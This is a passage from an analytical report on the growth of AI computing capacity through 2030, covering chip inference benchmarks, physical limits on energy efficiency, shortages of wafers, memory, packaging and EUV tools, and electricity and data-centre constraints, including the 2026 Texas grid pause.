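All these trends are based on peak arithmetic speed, but an operation on one chip design may do a different amount of work than an operation on another. *The Case for More Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI* gives the example of FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, whose basic operation combines larger blocks of data than a GPU's matrix multiplication and does more computation for each unit of data. Comparing RNGD with a GPU in FLOP/s does not capture that difference.

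In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and the links between chips to the comparison (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through a long task. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) that the system has already processed and stored, and the model handles about 1,000 new ones, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The chips must keep the stored data for every request in memory and read it repeatedly, so memory size, bandwidth and links can limit the chips well before arithmetic does.

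On this index, a GB300 can do eight times the work of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the world's capacity for agentic inference but only 50% of its peak 8-bit capacity. This difference explains most of the gap between the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity. Both figures compare all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to the same quarter of 2025. Uncertainty in shipments gives the inference figure a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold.

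Epoch AI expects growth on the index to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, a slower rate of growth than that of the whole stock. If sales kept growing at that rate, inference capacity would eventually double about every seven months instead of every five and a half. In Epoch AI's model, the next chip, Nvidia's Rubin VR200, has 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, a smaller improvement than the eightfold step before it.

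The index estimates potential performance and leaves out how well software uses each chip. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Nvidia claims much larger gains. It says its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, and in a preview of Vera Rubin it claims up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt. These are the vendor's best cases. They measure output per unit of power, not per chip, and the Rubin figure applies at one chosen operating point, so they are compatible with a much smaller average gain.

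### How many doublings physics allows

A chip that erases information must release heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum for each bit:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is k_B × T without the factor ln 2. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

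Real chips need much more. Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which each switch of a transistor turns stored electrical energy into heat. Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy that a CMOS chip could use for one operation as the sum of two terms:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the heat from N transistor switches, each releasing Q joules. The second is the energy needed to charge the wires, assuming one wire per switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it holds per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. Leakage, the current that flows when a transistor is idle, was too small to matter.

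They gave each quantity a wide range. For example, a 4-bit operation might need between 30 and 3,000 switches, and the voltage might be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and obtained a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction.

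The table shows the number of doublings between the H100 and each limit. The Landauer rows are based on the assumption that a 4-bit operation erases 30 bits, the smallest number of switches that Ho and colleagues consider. They expect reliable storage to need 10 to 100 times the minimum energy.

| Limit on energy efficiency | Improvement over the H100 | Doublings | Years at one doubling every 2.4 years |
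|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, central estimate | 207x | 7.7 | 18 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation either way | about 40x to 1,000x | 5.4 to 10 | 13 to 24 |
| Landauer, with a margin for reliability | about 5,000x to 50,000x | 12 to 16 | 30 to 38 |
| Landauer, bare minimum | about 500,000x | 19 | 46 |

On the central estimate, the present trend would reach the CMOS limit around 2040, but progress could slow well before then. The 2022 roadmap projects no fall in the capacitance of wires over 15 years and a supply voltage of 0.6 volts by 2037. Together with its forecast for transistor spacing, that would make the wires only 1.7 times as efficient, whereas growth of 34% a year would multiply efficiency by about 80 over the same 15 years. Designers would have to make up most of the difference by switching fewer transistors per operation.

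The energy limit eventually limits price too. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, the cost of an operation would fall only 11-fold at today's efficiency. If free chips also reached the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit, an operation would become about 2,300 times cheaper, or 11 doublings, as long as the price of electricity stayed the same. At an improvement of 30% to 50% a year, that would take 19 to 29 years.

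Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves out other kinds of hardware that might get past the CMOS limit. Reversible computing recovers the energy stored in transistors instead of turning it into heat, and in principle it can avoid Landauer's minimum because it does not erase information. Its designers would have to show that it saves more energy than the recovery circuits use, and that the chips are fast enough to be worth buying. Reversible circuits generally save more energy when they switch more slowly. At H100 prices, a chip that used half the energy per operation but ran at half the speed would cost almost twice as much per operation, because most of the cost is hardware.

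Optical hardware sends signals as light, which avoids the energy needed to charge long wires. This saving would have to exceed the energy used to convert signals between light and electricity, with most of the data still in electronic memory. Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous currents or voltages and can multiply them inside the memory that stores them. They would have to keep large models accurate despite electrical noise, and still save energy after converting the results to digital form. A low-energy laboratory device is weak evidence for any of these approaches. The measured cost and energy use of running a full-size model, including memory and networking, would be stronger evidence.

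### Whether AI could speed up chip design

AI systems could help engineers write circuit descriptions, arrange the parts of a chip and look for errors, but this would shorten only part of the time needed to develop a new generation of chips. The company sends the finished design to the factory, a step known as tape-out. The factory prepares the masks that carry the circuit pattern and spends months processing the first wafers. Engineers then test the chips and correct any faults before large-scale production begins.

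Suppose a chip generation takes two years to design and one year to get from tape-out to large-scale production. AI that made design ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to about 14, and instant design would cut it to 12. If each generation doubled the speed that a dollar buys and had to wait for the one before it, the doubling time could not fall below a year. Companies can release chips more often by overlapping generations, as they already do. But every release needs its own masks, tests and production start, and a generation that replaces another after three months has had little time to improve on it.

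New chips also take time to spread. Blackwell's share of spending passed half about two quarters after sales began and approached 80% two quarters later. In mid-2026, more than a year and a half after sales began, Blackwell made up only half of the peak capacity of all AI chips sold.

AI might help most by finding designs that waste fewer transistors and move less data. This would bring efficiency gains sooner but wouldn't raise the physical limit. If engineers with AI tools achieved all 7.7 doublings up to the central CMOS limit within five years, energy efficiency would double about every eight months and then stop. If it doubled every month, it would reach the same limit in less than eight months. Better factory processes would take longer to develop than better designs, because engineers have to test each change on real wafers.

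## How many chips can be made

New compute also grows because the industry makes more chips. A few companies control each step of production. Making a chip takes about four months in existing plants, but adding plants takes years.

### From wafer to server

Production starts with a logic wafer, a 12-inch silicon disc on which a factory builds dozens of AI processors. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced wafers. The leading AI chips come from its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, which are named for generations of technology and no longer for the size of any part of a transistor. The factory prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to Euronext (2026).

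SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. HBM needs far more factory capacity per bit than other DRAM. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that it takes about three times as many wafers, and nearly four times as many in the latest generation, HBM4.

TSMC then joins the processors and memory in a step called advanced packaging. In its version, CoWoS, the processors and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. When a package fails, TSMC usually has to scrap the processors and memory attached to it.

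Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the chips in servers. A server also needs central processors, network chips and ordinary memory, some of which compete with AI chips for factory capacity. For example, TSMC makes the central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems on a 3-nanometre process. Each processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor.

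| Step | Who controls it | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | TSMC (about 90%) | Fabrication about 16 weeks before the chip ships, with the wafer complete about 10 weeks before |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Ready at least 8 weeks before |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Starts about 8 weeks before |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers | After the chip ships |

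These times are Epoch AI's estimates. Installation adds another three to six months, so a chip is in use seven to ten months after the factory makes its processor.

### What AI can take from other buyers

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of silicon, memory and packaging went to the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It added the number of chips that each company sold to the number that Nvidia and AMD held in stock or had in production. It then multiplied the total for each type of chip by the amount of each component that one chip needs, allowing for faulty parts.

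Epoch AI estimated supply from three kinds of evidence. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nanometres. It took packaging capacity from industry reports, because TSMC doesn't publish it. It measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market. It also matched chips to the components available when TSMC was making them, since a chip sold in January contains a processor made the previous autumn.

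By this method, the four designers used over 90% of the packaging and HBM but only about 12% of the leading-edge logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for logic and shows that the designers' share of packaging fell from nearly all in early 2025 to between 80% and 85% as TSMC added capacity.

Few other products need CoWoS or HBM, so AI designers would buy most of the supply even in a glut, and their large share does not prove that either component is scarce. The shares do show how much AI designers could still take from other buyers. For packaging, that is almost nothing, so any large increase would require building more packaging capacity.

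Phones, PCs and network equipment use most logic wafers. If AI chip designers outbid every other customer, they could raise their share from 12% to 100%, an 8.3-fold increase. This one-time gain is about three doublings, enough to sustain a one-month doubling time for about three months.

Designers are already using up the room for AI to take a larger share of chip output, at least at 3 nanometres. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the central processors and network chips in AI servers. Raising AI's share from 60% to 100% would add less than one doubling, and raising it from 86% would add only about a fifth of one. More room remains on the 5-nanometre process, but designers are moving their new chips away from it.

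Making AI chips from a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would add only about a tenth to that year's new compute, if new compute grows 2.5-fold to about 33 million H100e. Chiam and colleagues calculate that those wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips, which is about 3.5 million H100e. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging.

Memory makers could also move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free 7% of all DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed capacity would increase HBM supply by only 20% to 27%.

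The same figures imply that HBM takes 20% to 28% of all DRAM wafers. Moving every DRAM wafer to HBM would therefore give about two doublings of HBM output, and this too could be done only once. It would leave no DRAM for phones, PCs or the ordinary memory in AI servers, and the industry would still need new equipment to stack and test the extra HBM.

### The shortages of late 2026

A shortage of packaging capacity held back chip production in late 2024 and early 2025 but has since eased. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce that TSMC's packaging capacity would fall about 20% short of demand in early 2026 and about 10% short by the end of the year. In October, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company would ensure enough CoWoS packaging capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises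 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Part of the improvement may come from the shortage of wafers. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill. Designers can also get packaging from other firms, such as Amkor and ASE, or from Intel, which has its own method. They have far fewer alternatives to TSMC for leading-edge wafers.

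In January 2026, TSMC's management regarded its own wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia, Amazon and Google are all moving at about the same time to the 3-nanometre process that TSMC built mainly for phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to run above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. They expected the shortage to last about two more years, because TSMC has to build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines.

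TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once the process reaches its original target, but it has made an exception for 3 nanometres. New plants should start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter, followed by a second Tainan plant and one in Japan in 2028. These dates come from TSMC's October earnings call, transcribed in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which adds capacity sooner but reduces 5-nanometre output.

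Memory supply is at least as tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably continue through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive expects it to last through 2030, but his company benefits when customers believe that and sign long contracts, so his forecast is weaker evidence than the suppliers having sold out.

AI chips now need much more memory, as spending on components shows. The four designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. As each chip needs more memory, the same supply of HBM is enough for fewer chips.

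If all three HBM suppliers have passed Nvidia's tests and sold out, the total number of chips still depends on how much memory they can make. TechSoda argues that certification, not capacity, is now the constraint on memory, because HBM has to pass those tests before it can go into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia approved HBM4 from all three suppliers in June. Certification does affect which supplier gets the orders. Early estimates gave SK Hynix 60% to 70% of the orders for Rubin and Samsung 20% to 30%.

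Both logic and memory factories need EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) planned to produce about 65 standard EUV systems in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. By October, it expected that even this output would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The company is looking for ways to raise output further in 2028 but has given no new target.

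TSMC has also become a little more cautious about equipment. In July, Huang said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. In October, he described the supply of equipment as tight but said TSMC had arranged its purchases well in advance.

### How fast each step can grow

Packaging has grown much faster than the other steps. The table compares the fastest yearly growth in the available figures with the latest plans.

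| Step | Fastest growth in a year | Doubling time at that rate | Latest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, for all uses | 53% (2025) | 20 months | Four new 3 nm plants in 2027 and 2028; 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| CoWoS packaging capacity | 159% (2024) | 9 months | 43% to 86% in 2026 |
| HBM sales, in dollars | 94% (2025) | 13 months | ASML's sales to memory makers to rise 75% in 2026 |
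| Standard EUV machines shipped | 48% (2026, expected) | 21 months | 30% in 2027, and perhaps 30% in 2028 |

The wafer figure is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which total about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Growth had slowed by the last quarter of 2025, when output was only 30% higher than a year earlier.

TSMC's revenue suggests that growth picked up again in 2026. If wafers still bring in about 85% of the company's revenue, as they did at the end of 2025, its revenue from wafers at 5 nanometres and below was about 57% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The number of wafers sold probably grew less, because newer wafers cost more.

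Packaging grew so quickly partly because it started from a small base, about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023. It is also cheaper to expand. TSMC plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 70% to 80% for advanced processes and only 10% to 20% for packaging, testing and mask making combined. Packaging growth for 2026 is given as a range because analysts' estimates of year-end capacity run from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month.

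The HBM figure overstates the growth in physical supply if prices rose. It was already falling by late 2025, when fourth-quarter sales were 49% higher than a year earlier. ASML's sales to memory makers give some idea of future supply, since ASML (2026) says customers are speeding up their expansion plans. But these sales measure investment, and new machines take time to produce memory.

For now, supplies of 3-nanometre wafers and HBM limit chip production, and neither can grow much faster until new plants open. After 2027, EUV machines could become the main limit, because their planned growth is only 30% a year and both wafer and HBM plants need them.

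EUV capacity would grow by less than 30% a year, because the 30% is growth in yearly shipments, which add to the machines chipmakers already use. If, for illustration, 300 machines were in use at the end of 2025, yearly shipments of 65, 85 and 110 would bring the total to 560 by the end of 2028, an increase of 23% a year.

Faster machines would add to this. ASML plans to introduce a model in 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the present one, and it sells upgrades for older machines. But the newest memory and logic processes need more lithography for each wafer, which offsets part of the gain.

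Thirty per cent a year is therefore a reasonable assumption for growth in leading-edge wafer production over several years. If each wafer also provided 30% more computing speed every year, and AI's share of the wafers stayed the same, new compute would grow 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months. To keep doubling every nine months, AI's share would have to rise by almost half each year. Starting from 12% in 2025, it would reach 100% in a little over five years.

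If wafer output instead kept growing at its 2025 rate of 53%, the same reserve would last nearly nine years, but diversion would still only postpone the slowdown. The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumed gain in speed per wafer, and memory could impose a tighter limit in either case.

### Why high prices bring supply slowly

High prices have encouraged companies to build more plants. TSMC raised its spending plans in July, added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona and now has nearly 20 plants under construction. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for the EUV machines. If the shortage persists, current expansion plans may well be too small.

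But the response has been slow. The rush to build AI data centres began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching large-scale production now takes five to seven years. Building another plant for an existing process is quicker. TSMC announced the second Tainan plant in October 2026 and expects it to start production in the first half of 2028.

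High prices for other products can also draw capacity away from AI chips. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, so memory makers had a reason to switch production to it. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM prices had risen so much that profit margins were close to or above those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI companies would have to pay more than their current contract prices to get more HBM, which would raise the cost of compute.

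Chipmakers have good reasons to be cautious about adding capacity. During a shortage, customers often order the same parts from several suppliers, then cancel the extra orders when supplies improve. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* quotes the analyst Stacy Rasgon, who believes chip companies have very little idea what future demand will be. Another analyst, Ben Bajarin, told the publication that chipmakers fear having capacity they can't use seven or eight years from now. Memory makers in particular have gone through repeated booms and busts. Micron has said it can meet only about half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers, even as it raises its spending.

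Suppose a company is building a plant for a product whose sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, and the plant takes two years to complete. The company has to plan for about six times today's sales. If sales grow only 1.7-fold a year, they will be less than three times today's level when the plant opens, and more than half of the capacity will stand idle. By contrast, a company that builds too little loses some sales but can charge high prices in the meantime. TSMC's gross margin was about 66% in the third quarter of 2026.

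TSMC tries to reduce this risk by checking demand for itself. It plans capacity with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them, and it has sent teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres. 张 reports that the results were good, although Wei remained cautious about 2027 because consumer demand was weak.

Long-term contracts may make chipmakers more willing to add capacity. ASML says its chipmaking customers have signed more long-term agreements with their own buyers, and some of these chipmakers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. The agreements shift some of the risk to the buyers and could support faster growth late in the decade. They can do little to raise output in 2027, since ASML had already received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for that year by July 2026.

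## How much power and how many data centres can be built

New chips are useful only once a data centre has the electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) if they all ran at full power at once. That is close to the peak demand of New York State. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

Epoch AI reached this figure by multiplying the number of each type of chip sold by its rated maximum power, then multiplying the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. It based the 2.5 on a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally assumes that cooling and losses in power equipment add 20% to 40% to the computing hardware's power use. The other parts of the servers and the network must therefore use about as much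 power as the chips.

Actual power use is lower, because chips rarely all run at their maximum at once. Installation delays also meant that only 60% to 80% of the capacity was running at the end of 2025, and that portion would draw roughly 18 to 24 GW at full power.

Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI, the highest power capacity at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Compute per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen about 1.4-fold a year.

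The same calculation works for AI as a whole. If each year total compute grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves by a third, the power needed grows about 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach about 105 GW by the end of 2027 and nearly 700 GW by the end of 2030.

### What the International Energy Agency expects

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised this to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The table compares these projections with the IEA's figures for world electricity consumption, taken from Down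 To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh | 950 to 1,000 TWh |
| Average power this represents | 55 GW | 108 to 114 GW |
| World electricity consumption | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | about 3% |

The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). This was more than it consumed, because power plants use some electricity themselves and the grid loses some on the way to users.

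Data centres account for a small part of the growth in world electricity use. The IEA expects consumption to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, with data centres accounting for about 100 TWh of each year's increase. In China, which uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, consumption should grow 5.5% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). That increase is more than all the world's data centres use in a year. In the United States, where developers are building most of the largest AI sites, the IEA expects growth of only about 2%.

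Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025. The IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. If the energy efficiency of chips kept improving by a third a year, that would be enough power for compute to double about every 16 months.

TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA expects the world's 120 GW of data centre capacity to double by 2030, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, or about 90 GW. This projection may prove too low, because on the 13-month doubling time above, AI would need those extra 90 GW by early 2028. It is also weak evidence that power itself will limit growth, since the IEA also allowed for shortages of packaging and memory chips.

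The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large sites built specifically for AI. Their total capacity rose from less than 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, doubling about every seven months. However, that growth started from a very low base, and many AI chips run in other data centres. The 93 sites should reach about 50 GW when complete.

### Where a large site gets its electricity

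Most developers want a grid connection. The grid can draw on many power plants, so a data centre doesn't need its own spare generators for every breakdown. But the utility must first study whether the local network can carry the load, and may then have to build substations and transmission lines. According to TechRadar's account of the IEA outlook, renewable power projects generally take one to five years, and transmission can take three to five times as long.

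More than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage projects and large electricity users are waiting for grid connections worldwide. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports this IEA figure, along with the agency's estimate that yearly grid spending must rise by about half from $400 billion to meet 2030 demand.

Many of the data centres in these queues will never be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will complete half of the proposed sites larger than 100 megawatts (MW), and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that data centres will use 25% of the planned total. That estimate is probably a little low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans.

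Developers can avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 the IEA had counted plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. In its earlier study, the IEA projected that only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas would be running by 2030, mostly in the United States, or about 3 to 5 GW added a year. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the on-site projects it tracked.

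An isolated gas plant also needs spare capacity for repairs and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generation than the data centre needs, so a 1 GW site would require 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas capacity. This worsens the shortage of gas turbines, orders for which rose 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale.

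Batteries can make data centres easier to supply with power. An AI data centre's load can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and batteries can smooth these swings. They can also carry part of the load when the grid is short of power, and the IEA suggests that grid operators could connect sites sooner in return for this flexibility. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

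Renewable power is growing on a much larger scale. According to Infobae, the IEA expects the world to add almost 4,800 GW between 2026 and 2031, or about 800 GW a year. But solar panels average only about a fifth to a quarter of their peak output, so a data centre that uses 1 GW around the clock would need 4 to 5 GW of panels and a lot of storage. Data centres also have to compete with every other user for this supply.

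Nuclear plants can run day and night, but they will add little capacity this decade. In 2024 Constellation Energy agreed to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft, and allowed about four years for the work. That reactor and the other planned American restarts, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, would together provide about 2.2 GW. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. New reactors take much longer. The two most recent in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years each to build, and each provides about 1.1 GW.

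By 2030, the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. Some countries' grids have much less room for data centres than others. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 GW would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the UK's.

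### How quickly a site can open

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure the time from the first visible land clearing or construction to the date when the site's total power reaches 1 GW. When it has no direct evidence of the opening date, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The dates are approximate, partly because high-resolution images are infrequent.

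Smaller projects can be much faster. xAI says it set up 100,000 Nvidia chips at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. It also brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and used Tesla batteries to smooth the load. Environmental groups objected that it was running turbines without air permits. The site needed roughly 150 MW at that stage.

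This speed has been hard to repeat at a larger scale. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the time for sites to reach 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years. Colossus 2 was the fastest, at a projected 12 months. But Epoch AI's later timeline lists only 560,000 H100e there in April 2026, more than 13 months after the site's first entry. At the site's present ratio of power to compute, that capacity would need about half a gigawatt, including cooling.

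Larger investments tend to take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for a data centre costing about $3 billion, and two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion. An AI company that wants to keep growing must therefore commit money further ahead, when it is less sure what demand will be once the site opens.

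In November 2026, the largest site by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The Abilene figure covers eight buildings, including two that Oracle, the owner, hasn't confirmed as open, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

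Current plans imply that the power record will grow more slowly. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If no other site passes that level before then, the record will have doubled about every 16 months from November 2026. Developers could announce larger sites, but a gigawatt-scale project would have to start very soon to open by mid-2028.

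### The pause in Texas

Texas has attracted many of these projects because it has abundant gas and relatively light regulation, but politics can quickly interrupt construction. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large electricity users, and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing grid power. The pause didn't cover smaller sites or those with no grid connection. Chevron, for example, is building an off-grid power plant for Microsoft.

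Abbott closed part of that gap on 21 September. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centre projects until ERCOT completed its audit. He also wanted data centres to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, so that households would not have to.

The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. Its first data centre permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at Starbase. But a permit to build doesn't include a grid connection, and The National Law Review had found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT has until 10 December to file two reports, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. The incoming governor, Gina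 Hinojosa, has promised another pause after she takes office in January 2027.

Developers in the queue had asked for more than 474 GW, which is far more than Texas could have built and over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it provisionally placed 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier for further study, and it excluded 302.2 GW from Batch Zero. Even the top tier equals nearly three-quarters of the record peak. The pause has therefore delayed some real projects, but it stopped far less than 474 GW of construction.

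### Whether money can solve the power shortage

Power generation makes up about 7% of the cost of a data centre, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. The owner can therefore afford to pay a lot more to get power sooner, since paying twice as much would raise the total cost by only about 7%. The essay calculates that paying $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of gas generation would give turbine makers enough extra money to cover 20 years of their present capital spending.

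Waiting can easily cost more than that. If the computing speed a dollar buys rises 49% a year, the same performance costs 18% less after six months. If chips make up half of a data centre's cost, leaving them idle for those six months would waste about 9% of the total, before counting lost revenue.

But high prices don't immediately produce more turbines. One company can pay to move ahead in the queue, but that only pushes another buyer back until manufacturers expand, and manufacturers face the same risk of overbuilding as chipmakers. Money is also less effective against local opposition, and a transmission line needs permission from many authorities along its route. Labour may be even scarcer than equipment, as the essay acknowledges, since companies can't mass-produce skilled workers.

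For the next year or two, chips are more likely than electricity to limit the world's total AI compute. Wafers and memory are already in short supply, while data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity use. But power already limits where companies can build and how soon a particular site can open.

After that, the order depends on how fast chip production grows. If a shortage of lithography machines slowed growth in compute to 1.7-fold a year, AI's power needs would grow only about 27% a year, close to what the IEA expects for AI-focused data centres. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would need about 650 GW more by the end of 2030. The IEA's forecast for all users implies that the world's average electricity use will rise by about 630 GW over five years. Even if the added AI data centres drew only half their maximum power on average, they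 would use about half of that increase.

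## How fast spending can grow

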